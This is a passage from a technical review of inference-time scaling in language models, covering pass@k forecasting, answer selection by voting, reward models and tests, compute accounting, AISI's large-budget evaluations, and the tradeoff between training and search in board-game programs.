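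Using 10,000 samples in total, about 78 per MATH problem, this method predicted the coverage measured with 10,000 samples per problem more accurately than the older methods did. Line-fitting often predicted coverage above 100 percent.

Iyengar got a less favourable result with a similar beta method. Using 32 samples per problem on MATH and CodeContests, the method missed the true coverage by an average of 3.3 points over horizons up to 8,192 samples, compared with 2.6 points for a power-law fit. The choice of power-law formula may explain part of the disagreement. The regression that Kazdan and colleagues describe makes coverage itself a power of k, so it can predict coverage above 100 percent, which the exponentiated form from Brown and colleagues cannot do.

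*What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (2026) showed that n attempts per problem determine only the first n moments of the distribution of success rates, which are the averages of p, p² and so on up to pⁿ, where p is a problem's success rate. Coverage at any k larger than n also depends on higher moments, so no choice of curve can remove this limit. With one attempt per problem, an evaluator learns only the average success rate. If this is 20 percent, every problem might have a success rate of 20 percent, or a fifth of the problems might always be solved and the rest never. Ten attempts would give 89 percent coverage in the first case and 20 percent in the second. Testing a million problems once each would not distinguish the two cases. A forecast beyond n attempts therefore depends partly on an assumption about the shape of the distribution, and evaluators should report the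 range of forecasts consistent with the data.

Other work from 2026 makes the beta assumption do more:

- *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) drops each problem as soon as the model solves it. If the density near zero is a power of p, the success rates of the remaining problems approach a beta distribution after several rounds, so the exponent can be estimated without a full pass@k evaluation.
- *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) lets the mean and spread of the distribution depend on a model's size and training data, which gives forecasts of pass@k for combinations that nobody has tested.

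All these methods concern right-or-wrong answers. For answers with a numerical score, *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (Li, Qian and Mou, 2026) uses a small number of samples to predict the expected best score of a much larger number, N. The method keeps only the top-scoring samples, finds the normal distribution whose upper tail has the same mean and variance, and calculates the expected maximum of N draws from it. For a small Llama model on a competition mathematics problem, the upper tail of 5,000 reward-model scores looked normal, although the rest of the distribution did not. The method predicts the reward model's score, not the quality of the answer.

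### When the system has to pick one answer

A system with a proof checker can turn nearly all of its coverage into success, but most tasks have no such checker. Brown and colleagues tested three common ways to select an answer on GSM8K and MATH: taking a majority vote among the final answers, picking the answer that a reward model scores highest, and taking a vote weighted by reward-model score. With the smaller Llama model on MATH, coverage rose from 82.9 percent at 100 samples to 98.4 percent at 10,000. Over the same range, the success rate of the best selection method rose from 40.5 percent to 41.4 percent.

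Accuracy under voting plateaus because, as the number of samples grows, it approaches the share of problems for which the model's most common answer is correct. A correct answer that turns up once in 10,000 tries makes no difference to the vote. Suppose 30 percent of a model's samples for a problem give the right answer, 40 percent give the same wrong answer, and the rest are scattered. A single sample is right 30 percent of the time, but a vote over thousands of samples almost always picks the wrong answer. More samples can therefore lower accuracy on some problems while raising it on others.

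A reward model scores each answer separately, so it could in principle identify a correct answer even when correct answers are rare. The reward model in this experiment ranked highly on a reasoning leaderboard, but its performance still levelled off at around 100 samples. Most of the correct GSM8K answers that Brown and colleagues read included sound reasoning, even on problems that the language model rarely solved, so a better selector could have used that reasoning to identify them.

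### Tests that let wrong answers through

In programming, the usual selector is a set of tests, and a system can keep writing programs until one passes. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) examined how often the program that passes is correct. They used the original tests of two benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP, to accept or reject programs, then judged the accepted ones with much larger test suites for the same tasks. One accepted program was supposed to pick out the positive numbers in a list, but it also converted decimals to whole numbers. It passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers.

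Iyengar gives an exact formula for this situation. Let p be the chance that a sample is correct, t the chance that the tests accept a correct program, and f the chance that they accept a wrong one. A sample passes with probability s = tp + f(1 − p), and the chance of ending up with a correct program after at most N samples is

(tp/s) · (1 − (1 − s)^N)

As N grows, this approaches tp/s, the share of accepted programs that are correct. Suppose the tests accept every correct program and 10 percent of wrong ones. If the model solves a problem 20 percent of the time, the limit is 71 percent. If it solves a problem 2 percent of the time, the limit is 17 percent, even though coverage would approach 100 percent in both cases. With the same tests, an accepted program is much less likely to be correct on a harder problem, because a larger share of the sampled programs are wrong.

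A weak model can't catch up with a stronger one, however many samples it draws, if the share of its passing programs that are correct is lower than the stronger model's first-try accuracy. Stroebl and colleagues found several models that couldn't catch up with GPT-4o for this reason. They tested only coding, with human-written tests, but the same limit applies to any selector that sometimes accepts wrong answers.

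Repeated-sampling experiments found that accepted programs from weaker models were wrong more often. Iyengar reports what seems to be the opposite on HumanEval. The original tests accepted 1.5 percent of wrong programs from the weak model Vicuna-7B and 31 percent of those from GPT-4o. But the first finding is about the share of accepted programs that are wrong, while Iyengar's figures are the share of wrong programs that are accepted. Suppose a strong model is right 80 percent of the time and 31 percent of its wrong programs pass. About 7 percent of its accepted programs are then wrong. If a weak model is right 10 percent of the time and 1.5 percent of its wrong programs pass, about 12 percent of its accepted programs are wrong. The strong model's mistakes are subtler, but it makes so few that its accepted programs are still more reliable.

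The formula's value never falls as N grows, so extra attempts can't hurt if a wrong program is no worse than no program. Stroebl and colleagues also considered cases where it is worse. They gave a correct program a value of 1, no program a value of 0, and a wrong program a negative value as low as −8. When a wrong program was worth −4, the best number of attempts was 5 or fewer for all four Llama models they plotted. At that value, accepting a program is worthwhile only if it has more than an 80 percent chance of being correct. The first few attempts solve the easy problems, and the programs that pass later come mostly from hard ones, where that chance is lower. When the value of a wrong program was low enough, it was best to make no attempts.

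### When more samples make the answers worse

A reward model gives scores instead of a pass or fail, so drawing more samples can always turn up a higher score. Huang and colleagues tested this with four reward models and several language models. On GSM8K, with the smallest reward model, accuracy under best-of-n first rose with n and then fell. The average score of the selected answers kept rising because best-of-n was selecting answers that the reward model scored too highly.

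The table shows the change in the language model Phi-3-Mini's accuracy when using best-of-8,192 instead of a single answer. The MMLU results cover only that benchmark's mathematics and chemistry questions.

| Reward model (parameters) | GSM8K | MMLU | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST (1.4 billion) | −5.6% | −5.6% | +3.3% |
| Gemma-RM (2 billion) | +4.1% | +7.6% | +15.4% |
| Llama-RM (3 billion) | +12.1% | +25.4% | +41.7% |
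| ArmoRM (7 billion) | +13.1% | +16.2% | +21.7% |

The margins of error are about one point on GSM8K and four to six on the other two benchmarks, so the loss on MMLU could be chance, but the loss on GSM8K is clear. Every row uses 8,192 samples, which apply at most about 11.6 bits of selection by the best-of-n formula, yet the results range from a loss to a gain of more than 40 percent. The sample count measures the selection pressure on the selector's score, and the effect of that pressure on accuracy depends on how well the score tracks correctness. A larger selector is not always better, since the 3-billion-parameter reward model did better than the 7-billion one on two of the three benchmarks.

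Huang and colleagues proved a guarantee for best-of-n with an error term that grows with √n, and showed that the loss is that large in some cases. Even with the best choice of n, best-of-n can do worse than another method that uses the same reward model. The best n is also hard to find in practice because it differs from prompt to prompt.

The paper's own method, like soft best-of-n, controls the strength of selection with a separate setting. It calculates a cutoff score for each prompt, then picks an answer with probability proportional to how far its score exceeds the cutoff. With the smallest reward model on GSM8K, this turned the 5.6 percent loss into a 0.9 percent gain, which is within the margin of error of zero. With the largest, it gained 12.4 percent, slightly less than best-of-n, so cautious selection helps mainly when the reward model is poor.

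### Do stronger selectors remove the ceiling?

Iyengar also compared more elaborate selectors on answers from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct to questions from MATH-500, a selection from MATH, and GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. One selector, Weaver, combines the verdicts of many imperfect judges and reward models into a single score. On MATH-500, picking the answer with the highest Weaver score gave 86 percent accuracy with 4 samples and 93 percent with 64, while using language models as judges gave about 81 percent. These accuracies are much higher than the early plateaus, but the models and problems differ, so the results can't be compared directly. On GPQA, Weaver's top-scoring answers were right only about 43 percent of the time, and a single call to one judge did better, at 46 to 49 percent.

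Using more judges also has mixed results. A majority vote over nine judge calls makes the accepted answers more reliable only if it raises the acceptance of correct answers by a larger factor than the acceptance of wrong ones. On MATH-500, going from one call to nine raised acceptance from 93.1 to 95.5 percent for correct answers and from 50.7 to 53.4 percent for wrong ones. The relative increase was larger for wrong answers, and overall success hardly changed. The judges tend to make the same mistakes, and a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges. On GPQA, their errors overlapped less. Nine calls reduced the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter, and success rose by 1.2 points with 4 samples and by 4.8 points with 64.

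How strict the filter should be also depends on the number of samples. In an experiment on SWE-bench Verified, a language model estimated the probability that each proposed fix was correct. When a coding agent made only one attempt per issue, submitting every fix solved 32.5 percent of the issues. Submitting only fixes with an estimated probability of at least one half solved 25.1 percent, because the filter rejected some correct fixes and the agent had no second attempt. A lenient filter became worthwhile at two attempts, and a stricter one at four.

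## Do equal amounts of inference compute mean equal optimization?

A short answer from a small model and a long answer from a large one each count as one sample, although the second may take a hundred times as much computation. FLOPs put them on a single scale, but experiments mostly show that two systems using the same number of FLOPs on a question do not optimize to roughly the same degree.

### Counting the operations

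A language model does roughly two FLOPs per parameter for every token it processes, because it multiplies each parameter by some number and adds the result to a running total. Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, therefore use the approximation

inference FLOPs ≈ 2 × parameters × tokens generated

A model with 8 billion parameters does about 16 trillion FLOPs to write 1,000 tokens. Mixture-of-experts models send each token through only part of the network, so only the active parameters count. A model with 100 billion parameters, of which 10 billion are active for each token, uses about as much compute per token as an ordinary model with 10 billion.

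The approximation leaves out attention, the step in which a model compares each new token with all the earlier ones. In the standard design, attention adds roughly 4 × layers × width FLOPs for every earlier token, where the width is how many numbers represent a token inside the model. In a model with 8 billion parameters, 32 layers and a width of 4,096, attention adds 3 percent to the FLOPs for the next token after 1,000 tokens, and doubles them after about 30,000. With this model, one chain of 128,000 tokens takes about three times as many FLOPs as 64 separate answers of 2,000 tokens each, although the total number of tokens is the same.

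Suppose that a small model has 7 billion parameters and a large one has 70 billion, and that both write answers of 1,000 tokens. One answer from the large model takes 1.4 × 10¹⁴ FLOPs, as much as ten answers from the small model. On an easier question, the small model is right in 40 percent of samples and the large one in 70 percent. On a harder question, the rates are 1 and 30 percent. The table shows each model's chance of success with a perfect selector that uses no compute.

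| FLOPs | Model | Samples | Easier question | Harder question | Selection by the best-of-n formula (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 × 10¹⁴ | Small | 10 | 99.4% | 9.6% | 2.0 |
| 1.4 × 10¹⁴ | Large | 1 | 70% | 30% | 0 |
| 1.4 × 10¹⁵ | Small | 100 | over 99.99% | 63% | 5.2 |
| 1.4 × 10¹⁵ | Large | 10 | over 99.99% | 97% | 2.0 |

At the smaller budget, the small model does better on the easier question and the large model does better on the harder one. At the larger budget, the small model gets more than twice as many bits of selection but still solves the harder question less often.

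A real selector also uses compute. If a reward model with 7 billion parameters scores every answer, it doubles the compute needed for each of the small model's samples. The smaller budget then allows only five samples, and the chance of success on the easier question falls to 92 percent even if the reward model makes no mistakes.

### What tokens, time and money leave out

Evaluators often count tokens because they seldom know how many parameters a commercial model has. A token count ignores the size of the model, and different models split the same text into different numbers of tokens. The count also depends on whether the evaluator includes input tokens. Suppose an agent calls its model 100 times, each call adds 1,000 tokens to the conversation, and the model receives the whole conversation each time. The final conversation has 100,000 tokens, but the model has received almost 5 million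 tokens of input. Many systems store and reuse their calculations for text they have already processed, so the larger figure can greatly overstate the arithmetic.

Ranking inference methods by time can reverse their ranking by tokens. *Faster and Better LLMs via Latency-Aware Test-Time Scaling* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model on MATH-500. A single long chain of reasoning used fewer tokens than a majority vote among shorter chains. But the shorter chains could run in parallel, so the vote could reach the same accuracy 1.6 times faster. Elapsed time doesn't account for the number of processors used.

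A measure based on money can include costs other than running the model. METR (2026), a research organization that measures the abilities of AI agents, suggests including every cost, such as the cost of the experiments an agent runs while trying to speed up a program. But prices change, so the same sum may buy much more computation a year later.

### Very large token budgets

The main evidence on how results depend on inference compute comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested six Anthropic and OpenAI models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks. They also used earlier AISI results on two sets of hacking tasks, for a total of 12 models.

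Each run had a limit of 5 to 30 million tokens, including input and reasoning. When a conversation passed 130,000 tokens, the model replaced the earlier part with a summary. It could submit up to 999 answers, but the run ended if another model judged three or more answers in a row to be equivalent.

The experiment had two feedback conditions, with five runs per task in each. In one, the model learned only that the system had saved its answer. In the other, it learned whether the answer was correct, and the run ended with the first correct one. (For HealthBench, which awards partial credit, it learned how many points it had scored.) In both conditions, a run counted as a success if any submission was correct, even if the model later replaced it with a wrong one, so these scores, like coverage, are what a perfect selector would achieve.

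The table compares each benchmark's usual budget with the one in this study. The gains are averages over the six models and both conditions. They are in percentage points, except for HealthBench, which has its own point scale.

| Benchmark | Content | Tasks | Usual budget (tokens) | Budget in the study | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
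| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench | Command-line tasks | 86 | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | 100 | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | Medical questions | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The two large gains varied so much between models that the margins around them are almost as large as the gains themselves.

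On HealthBench, all six models levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens, and a budget 600 times larger added almost nothing. On TerminalBench, the gain was small because the usual budget was already large, but at 10 million tokens every model was still improving by at least one point per tenfold increase. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a summary of this work, reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25 percent. On a set of 71 hacking tasks, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens.

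Feedback changed what the model achieved with its tokens. On Humanity's Last Exam, the chance to resubmit added 25.2 points when the model learned whether its answers were correct, and 9.3 points when it didn't. On SWE-Bench Pro, the gains were 16.0 points with feedback and 12.7 without. The other three benchmarks showed no significant effect on eventual success. A message that an answer is right or wrong carries at most one bit of information and takes almost no computation, so a FLOP count would not reflect its effect.

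### One long run or ten short ones

McFadyen and colleagues also asked what happens if one run's token budget is split equally among ten independent runs. A task counts as solved if any of the ten solves it.

| Benchmark | One run | Ten runs | Change | Total tokens at which ten runs overtake one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 0.501 | 0.784 | +0.283 | about 23,000 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 0.417 | 0.606 | +0.189 | about 219,000 |
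| TerminalBench | 0.657 | 0.720 | +0.063 | 5 to 10 million |
| FrontierMath | 0.625 | 0.653 | +0.028 | 9 to 10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 0.673 | 0.701 | +0.028 | 23 to 30 million |

On the last three benchmarks, the model uses tools in an environment that changes as it acts. Each run needs millions of tokens to make progress, so ten short runs do worse than one long run until the budget is nearly at its limit.

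Three newer models, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, solved fewer FrontierMath tasks with ten runs than with one. But the benchmark had only twelve tasks, so each accounts for more than 8 percentage points of a model's score. The average gain of 0.028 equals two more successes across 72 model-task pairs. These figures are too imprecise to rank the two methods on FrontierMath, though they make a gain as large as the one on Humanity's Last Exam unlikely.

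The HealthBench gain may be partly an artefact of grading. A language model grades the answers, and for this comparison any answer that scored above the median of 0.38 counted as a success. In a check against two stronger graders, it scored 17 percent of answers more than 0.2 too high and 18 percent more than 0.2 too low. McFadyen and colleagues argue that such errors cancel out on average, but the ten-run score takes the best of many noisy grades, which tends to be too high. The result for Humanity's Last Exam is more reliable, since the grader marked only 1 of 2,186 wrong answers as correct.

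Equal token limits also don't guarantee equal token use. On Humanity's Last Exam, 98 percent of the runs without feedback ended because the model kept repeating an answer, and only 2 percent used up their tokens. A single run could leave much of its limit unused, whereas ten runs let the model start over ten times. Some of the advantage of ten runs therefore probably comes from more computation.

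McFadyen and colleagues produced the short runs in this comparison by truncating long runs during the analysis. METR points out that a truncated run is equivalent to a separate run with a smaller budget only if the agent's behaviour doesn't depend on what it expects to happen later. An agent told it had 1 million tokens might choose a quicker approach than one told it had 10 million.

Newer models tended to gain less from ten runs on all five benchmarks. This is partly expected, because they solve more tasks in one run and so have less room to improve. The evidence for a trend is also weak. The strongest of the five correlations between gain and release date was −0.73, for TerminalBench, and with only six models, a correlation at least that far from zero would occur by chance about 6 percent of the time.

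### The best allocation depends on difficulty

The best way to use a fixed amount of inference compute can also vary between questions in the same benchmark. Snell and colleagues showed this in 2024 with Google's PaLM 2 on 500 MATH questions. They sorted the questions into five difficulty levels by the model's success rate over 2,048 samples per question.

They first compared best-of-n with beam search, which builds solutions one step at a time. With a budget of 64, beam search writes 64 versions of the first step and keeps the 16 that a reward model scores highest. It then writes four continuations of each, and repeats this until the solutions are complete. On questions of medium difficulty, beam search consistently beat best-of-n. On the two easiest levels, beam search's accuracy fell as the budget rose from 4 to 256. On the hardest level, neither method made much progress.

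Snell and colleagues think that on easy questions, beam search exploits flaws in the reward model. Some beam search solutions ended in repetitive steps that added nothing, and others were only one or two steps long. Another method looked ahead up to three steps before scoring each step, so each candidate took four times as much compute. With total compute held equal, this method generally did worst, even though it searched deepest.

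The second comparison was between independent answers and revisions. Snell and colleagues trained a model to read up to four of its earlier attempts and write a better one. With 128 answers per question, one long series of revisions worked best on easy questions, while several shorter series in parallel worked best on harder ones. A plausible reason is that a first attempt at an easy question is usually close to right and needs only corrections, but a hard question may call for a different approach.

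Snell and colleagues found that 64 answers could do better than best-of-256 when they chose the best mixture for each level of difficulty, a choice they call compute-optimal. The fourfold saving excludes the 2,048 samples used to estimate each question's difficulty, which is eight times the larger budget. They suggest that future systems could predict difficulty with less compute.

### Why serial and parallel compute are not interchangeable

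In some problems, each step needs the result of the one before. *Let Me Think!* (Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues, 2025) studies a puzzle of this kind. The model receives a starting point, two possible destinations and a shuffled list of links between numbered points. Exactly one destination is connected to the start, and the model has to say which.

The analysis models a chain of thought as a series of lookups, each of which finds the neighbours of one point in the puzzle. In the simplest version, the links form two separate paths. If each path is 100 links long, 99 lookups are enough to find the answer with certainty, but with 49 or fewer, any method is right exactly half the time. A majority vote among a million chains of 49 lookups is also right only half the time.

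Another version has a series of forks, each with a short branch and one twice as long that meet again further on. Suppose there are 20 forks and each short branch has 5 links. The shortest route then has 100 links, so a chain of only 100 lookups reaches the destination only if it happens to take the short branch at every fork. The chance of that is less than one in a million, so it would take about a million samples to expect one success. By a theorem in the paper, a single chain of 300 lookups can give the right answer at least 91 percent of the time.

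These results assume that a chain of thought works by such lookups and, in the version with forks, that it can look up only points it has already found. Mirtaheri and colleagues support these assumptions with earlier work on the limits of language models, but don't prove them. They also prove a theorem that doesn't need these assumptions, for transformers, the usual architecture of language models, with a fixed number of layers and limited numerical precision. It shows that one long chain can solve every puzzle of this type. The theorem covers voting only when the chains stay the same length as the puzzles grow. In that case, a majority vote does hardly better than guessing on large puzzles, even if the number of chains grows as any fixed power of the puzzle's size. The theorem assumes a conjecture in complexity theory that a certain class of shallow circuits can't solve some problems that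 need very little memory.

The experiments tested a small transformer trained on the puzzle and a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek. For both models, there was a range in which a slightly shorter chain required many more samples to compensate.

*The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) claims more broadly that many important problems contain long sequences of dependent steps that parallel hardware can't shorten much. It assumes that some problems with efficient step-by-step solutions have no fast parallel ones, which most complexity theorists believe. Both the hypothesis and the theorem about transformers concern what happens as problems grow, so an evaluator can't use them to determine how long a chain a particular exam question needs.

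On Humanity's Last Exam, the models in the AISI study did worse with one long run than with several short ones. In principle, a long run can always imitate ten short ones by starting afresh nine times, so its only disadvantages should be lower speed and the extra compute needed for attention. The instructions suggested trying a different approach, but the models tended to come back to the same answer.

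### When longer reasoning lowers accuracy

Extra computation sometimes makes the answer worse. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema et al., 2025) introduces tasks on which models became less accurate as they reasoned for longer, such as simple counting questions padded with irrelevant details.

The main curves in the AISI study could not have shown such a decline, because a run keeps its credit once it has submitted a correct answer. McFadyen and colleagues therefore also scored the runs without feedback by their first or last submission. Both rules gave lower solve rates on most benchmarks, and the difference was largest on HealthBench, where models found a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. On SWE-Bench Pro the models kept their correct answers, and the scoring rule made no difference.

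Models released as late as March 2026 thus still discarded good answers on some tasks. They were revising answers they had already submitted, which is somewhat different from the effect that Gema and colleagues studied. McFadyen and colleagues also limited each call to 16,000 tokens of reasoning, because accuracy on Humanity's Last Exam reportedly peaks at that setting. More reasoning in a single call apparently doesn't help there and may lower accuracy, which is closer to the effect Gema and colleagues studied.

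The revision model that Snell and colleagues trained had a similar weakness. It turned about 38 percent of correct answers back into wrong ones, most likely because its training examples contained only wrong attempts followed by a right one, so it had learned to change any answer it was given. Snell and colleagues therefore chose the best answer from the whole series instead of taking the last. This limits the harm from extra revisions if the system can recognize its good answers.

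### Curves instead of single scores

The gap between two models can also depend on the token limit. AISI estimates a model's time horizon, which is the time a skilled human needs for a task that the model has an 80 percent chance of completing. When the limit on hacking tasks rose from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, the best models' horizon rose from about 2 hours to about 14. Newer models gained more from the extra tokens, so the trend in horizons over the past year was about 60 percent steeper at the higher limit.

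Lowering the token limit makes models fail the longest tasks first. In AISI's simulated attack on a computer network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, no model finished with a budget of less than 30 million tokens. An evaluator who set the limit at 10 million would see every model fail and might wrongly conclude that they lacked the ability.

McFadyen and colleagues recommend that evaluators report performance over a range of budgets and state how many submissions they allowed, what feedback the model received, and how they divided the computation between runs. Comparisons between generations of models should use the same rules and the same wide range of budgets. AISI is also trying to define a minimum informative budget for each evaluation, by checking whether a model still solves harder tasks as the budget grows.

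These curves usually show compute on a logarithmic scale, so they need careful reading. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* makes this point about the charts OpenAI used to introduce its o1 model. A straight line on such a chart means that each equal gain requires multiplying compute by the same factor. If every tenfold increase adds 10 percentage points, going from 40 to 70 percent takes a thousand times as much compute.

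A curve can also describe a single problem. In May, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved Paul Erdős's conjecture about the unit-distance problem, which he posed in 1946. The problem asks how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős conjectured that the number grows only slightly faster than n, but the model constructed arrangements in which it grows substantially faster. After checking the proof, OpenAI measured how often its models solve the problem with different amounts of test-time compute. According to Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s math breakthrough played to AI’s strengths*, the model succeeds only about half the time even with the largest amount of compute.

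If runs are independent, four runs at that budget have a 94 percent chance of producing at least one proof. A proof counts as only 1 bit of optimization relative to the model's success rate per run, but far more relative to what mathematicians had managed in 80 years. The curve covers only one problem, which OpenAI already knew its model could solve, so it doesn't show how often the same compute would solve other open problems.

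Extra information can also substitute for compute. Understanding AI reports that Xiao Ma, a researcher at the University of Michigan, got a proof from GPT-5.5, which was already publicly available, by giving it a small hint. A hint takes few tokens to read but may greatly reduce how much a model has to search.

### How compute does on the four tests

Results often improve with more inference compute when nothing else changes, and on some hacking and software tasks they keep improving up to tens of millions of tokens. But scores on HealthBench stopped rising almost at once, and beam search got worse on easy MATH questions as its budget grew. More compute improves results more reliably on tasks where a model can check its work, for example by running code, than on tasks where feedback is weak.

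Different systems can differ in strength even with equal compute. AISI reports that one recent model had a time horizon of about 40 minutes at 2.5 million tokens, while the best models reached about 2 hours with the same budget. Even a single model can get quite different results from the same budget, depending on how the tokens are divided between runs.

Inference FLOPs reflect the optimization done in training only through model size, since a larger model uses more FLOPs per token. If two models have the same architecture and size but one was trained on ten times as much data, both use the same number of FLOPs per token, even if the one trained on more data performs much better.

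Compute is easier to inflate with wasted work than any of the other counts. A model uses more FLOPs when it pads its reasoning with repetition or resubmits the same answer 999 times, which is why McFadyen and colleagues needed a rule against resubmission. Even without such waste, extra compute can improve results very little. On SWE-Bench Pro, the last 14 million tokens of each run's budget raised the average score by 0.3 points.

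## How much search can training replace?

Measures of search and compute at test time leave out what a system learned in training, and a system that has learned more usually needs less search to do equally well. The clearest measurement of this tradeoff comes from Hex, a board game in which two players take turns placing tokens, each trying to be first to connect their own two sides of the board. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) found that a system trained with ten times as much compute needed about one-fifteenth as much test-time compute to play equally well.

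### The Hex experiments

Jones trained about 200 networks with AlphaZero, a DeepMind method that combines a neural network with Monte Carlo tree search. AlphaZero learns by playing against itself. Like MuZero, it trains its network to imitate the results of its searches, so later searches use a better network and find better moves.

Hex suits this kind of experiment because its rules are simple and the game gets harder as the board grows. The boards ranged from 3×3 to 9×9, and the networks from one layer with a single neuron to eight layers of 1,024 neurons. Jones saved about 2,800 copies of the networks during training, and each copy played 1,024 games against every other copy for the same board size. Jones set the rating of the program MoHex to zero because it plays perfectly on boards this small, and the best networks matched that rating.

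With a search of 64 nodes per move, the best achievable rating rose by about 500 Elo points for every tenfold increase in training compute, until play was perfect. Each step up in board size multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by seven.

Jones then varied the search on the 9×9 board from 1 node to 512. A one-node search examines only the current position, so the program follows the network's suggestion. Larger searches made the same network much stronger, though the gains eventually levelled off. For each rating, Jones found the combinations of training and search that reached it with the least compute. On logarithmic scales, these combinations lie close to a straight line, along which ten times more training cuts the test-time compute needed by a factor of about fifteen. The line ends at a one-node search because the search can't be made any smaller.

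At that rate, replacing a 512-node search with a one-node search takes about 200 times as much training compute, if the network stays the same size. The rate also gives a rough value for search. If fifteen times as much search is worth the same 500 points as ten times as much training, then ten times as much search is worth about 425 points. (The 500-point figure comes from all the board sizes together, so this is only approximate.)

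Jones had expected test-time compute to be much smaller than training compute, and was surprised that one could so easily replace the other. But the exchange rate compares multiples, and the absolute amounts of compute are very different. A network with eight fully connected layers of 1,024 neurons needs about 17 million FLOPs to evaluate one node, and 8.6 billion for a 512-node search. Raising its training compute from 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁷ FLOPs, the limit that Jones set for the 9×9 board, takes as much compute as 10 million such searches. The better network needs only a fifteenth of the search, so the extra training reduces total compute after about 11 million moves. Jones explains the difference similarly, saying that a search has to find a good move in only one position, whereas training has to prepare the network for every position that may arise.

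### The highest number wins

According to Jones, a Hex agent with twice as much compute as its opponent wins about two-thirds of its games. A player with twice as much compute also wins about two-thirds of the time in a simple game where each player draws one random number per unit of compute and the highest number wins.

Suppose one player draws m numbers and the other draws n, all from the same distribution and without ties. Each of the m + n numbers is equally likely to be the highest, and m of them belong to the first player. The first player therefore wins with probability

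m / (m + n)

The odds are m to n. A player rated D Elo points above another has odds of 10^(D/400) to 1, so the difference in rating is

D = 400 · log₁₀(m / n)

In a simple model of a game, each player draws random numbers in proportion to its compute, and the highest number wins. Each player is therefore doing best-of-n with a perfect selector. A player with twice its opponent's compute has a two-thirds chance of winning, which is an advantage of about 120 Elo points. Ten times the compute gives an advantage of exactly 400 points. The distribution of the numbers affects how high the best one is likely to be, but not each player's chance of winning.

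Jones suggested that Hex might work similarly. Each agent would have a pool of strategies proportional to its compute, and the better strategy would win. On the evidence so far, Jones regarded the match as a lucky coincidence. The match is also inexact, since at 500 points per tenfold increase, an agent with twice the compute scores 70 percent.

Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, put such results into a more general form. If a player's strength grows as a power α of its compute C, its expected score against an opponent with compute C′ is

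1 / (1 + (C′/C)^α)

where α is the number of Elo points gained from a tenfold increase, divided by 400. The toy model has α = 1, and Neumann and Gros calculated about 1.3 for Hex. They then trained AlphaZero agents on Connect Four and on Pentago, in which players try to get five tokens in a row and rotate a quarter of the board at the end of each turn. Both games gave an exponent of 0.55.

| | Exponent | Elo from 10 times the training | Score with twice the training | Score with 10 times the training |
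|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy model | 1 | 400 | 67% | 91% |
| Hex | about 1.3 | about 500 | 70% | 95% |
| Connect Four and Pentago | 0.55 | 220 | 59% | 78% |

In the toy model's terms, doubling the training compute is like drawing about 2.4 times as many numbers for Hex and about 1.5 times as many for the other two games.

The branching factor doesn't explain the difference, because Connect Four has at most 7 moves per turn and Pentago up to 288, yet their exponents are the same. Neumann and Gros could not identify the cause. It could be the games themselves or the networks, since Jones varied both the number of layers and their width, while Neumann and Gros varied only the width. In either case, ten times more training does not add a fixed amount of strength, so there is little reason to expect the Hex exchange rate to hold in other games.

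Training can replace search in AlphaZero partly because most of the training consists of search. The network stores the results of those searches and applies them to new positions. Neumann and Gros estimated training compute by multiplying the number of training steps, the new positions per step, the rounds of search per position and the compute needed to run the network once. They left out the compute used to update the network because the program ran the network about 2,000 times to generate data for each learning update.

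### Networks that play without searching

Several groups have switched off a program's search to see how well its network plays alone. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's self-taught Go program, trained for about 40 days by playing 29 million games against itself. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) reports tournament ratings for two versions of it. The version that searched for five seconds per move was rated 5,185. The version without search, which always played the move with the highest probability from its network, was rated 3,055.

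In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues compared two similar chess programs, AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, with and without 400 rounds of tree search. In *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026), Braun trained a much smaller network for two and a half days on eight graphics processors and tested it with up to 100,000 rounds of search per move.

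| Program | Search | Elo, network alone | Elo with search | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | 5 seconds per move | 3,055 | 5,185 | 2,130 |
| AlphaZero (chess) | 400 rounds | 1,777 | 2,470 | 693 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 400 rounds | 2,292 | 2,858 | 566 |
| Braun's network | 100,000 rounds | 1,658 | 3,251 | 1,593 |

The ratings come from three different pools of opponents, so only the difference between a program's ratings with and without search means much across studies. That difference measures what search adds to that particular network, and it depends on how long the program searched.

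Without search, AlphaGo Zero's network was rated only 89 Elo points below AlphaGo Fan, an earlier DeepMind program that searched with 176 graphics processors and had beaten the European champion in 2015. The better network made up for nearly all of the earlier program's search. It was still far weaker than the full AlphaGo Zero program, against which it would score about one point in 200,000 games by the Elo formula.

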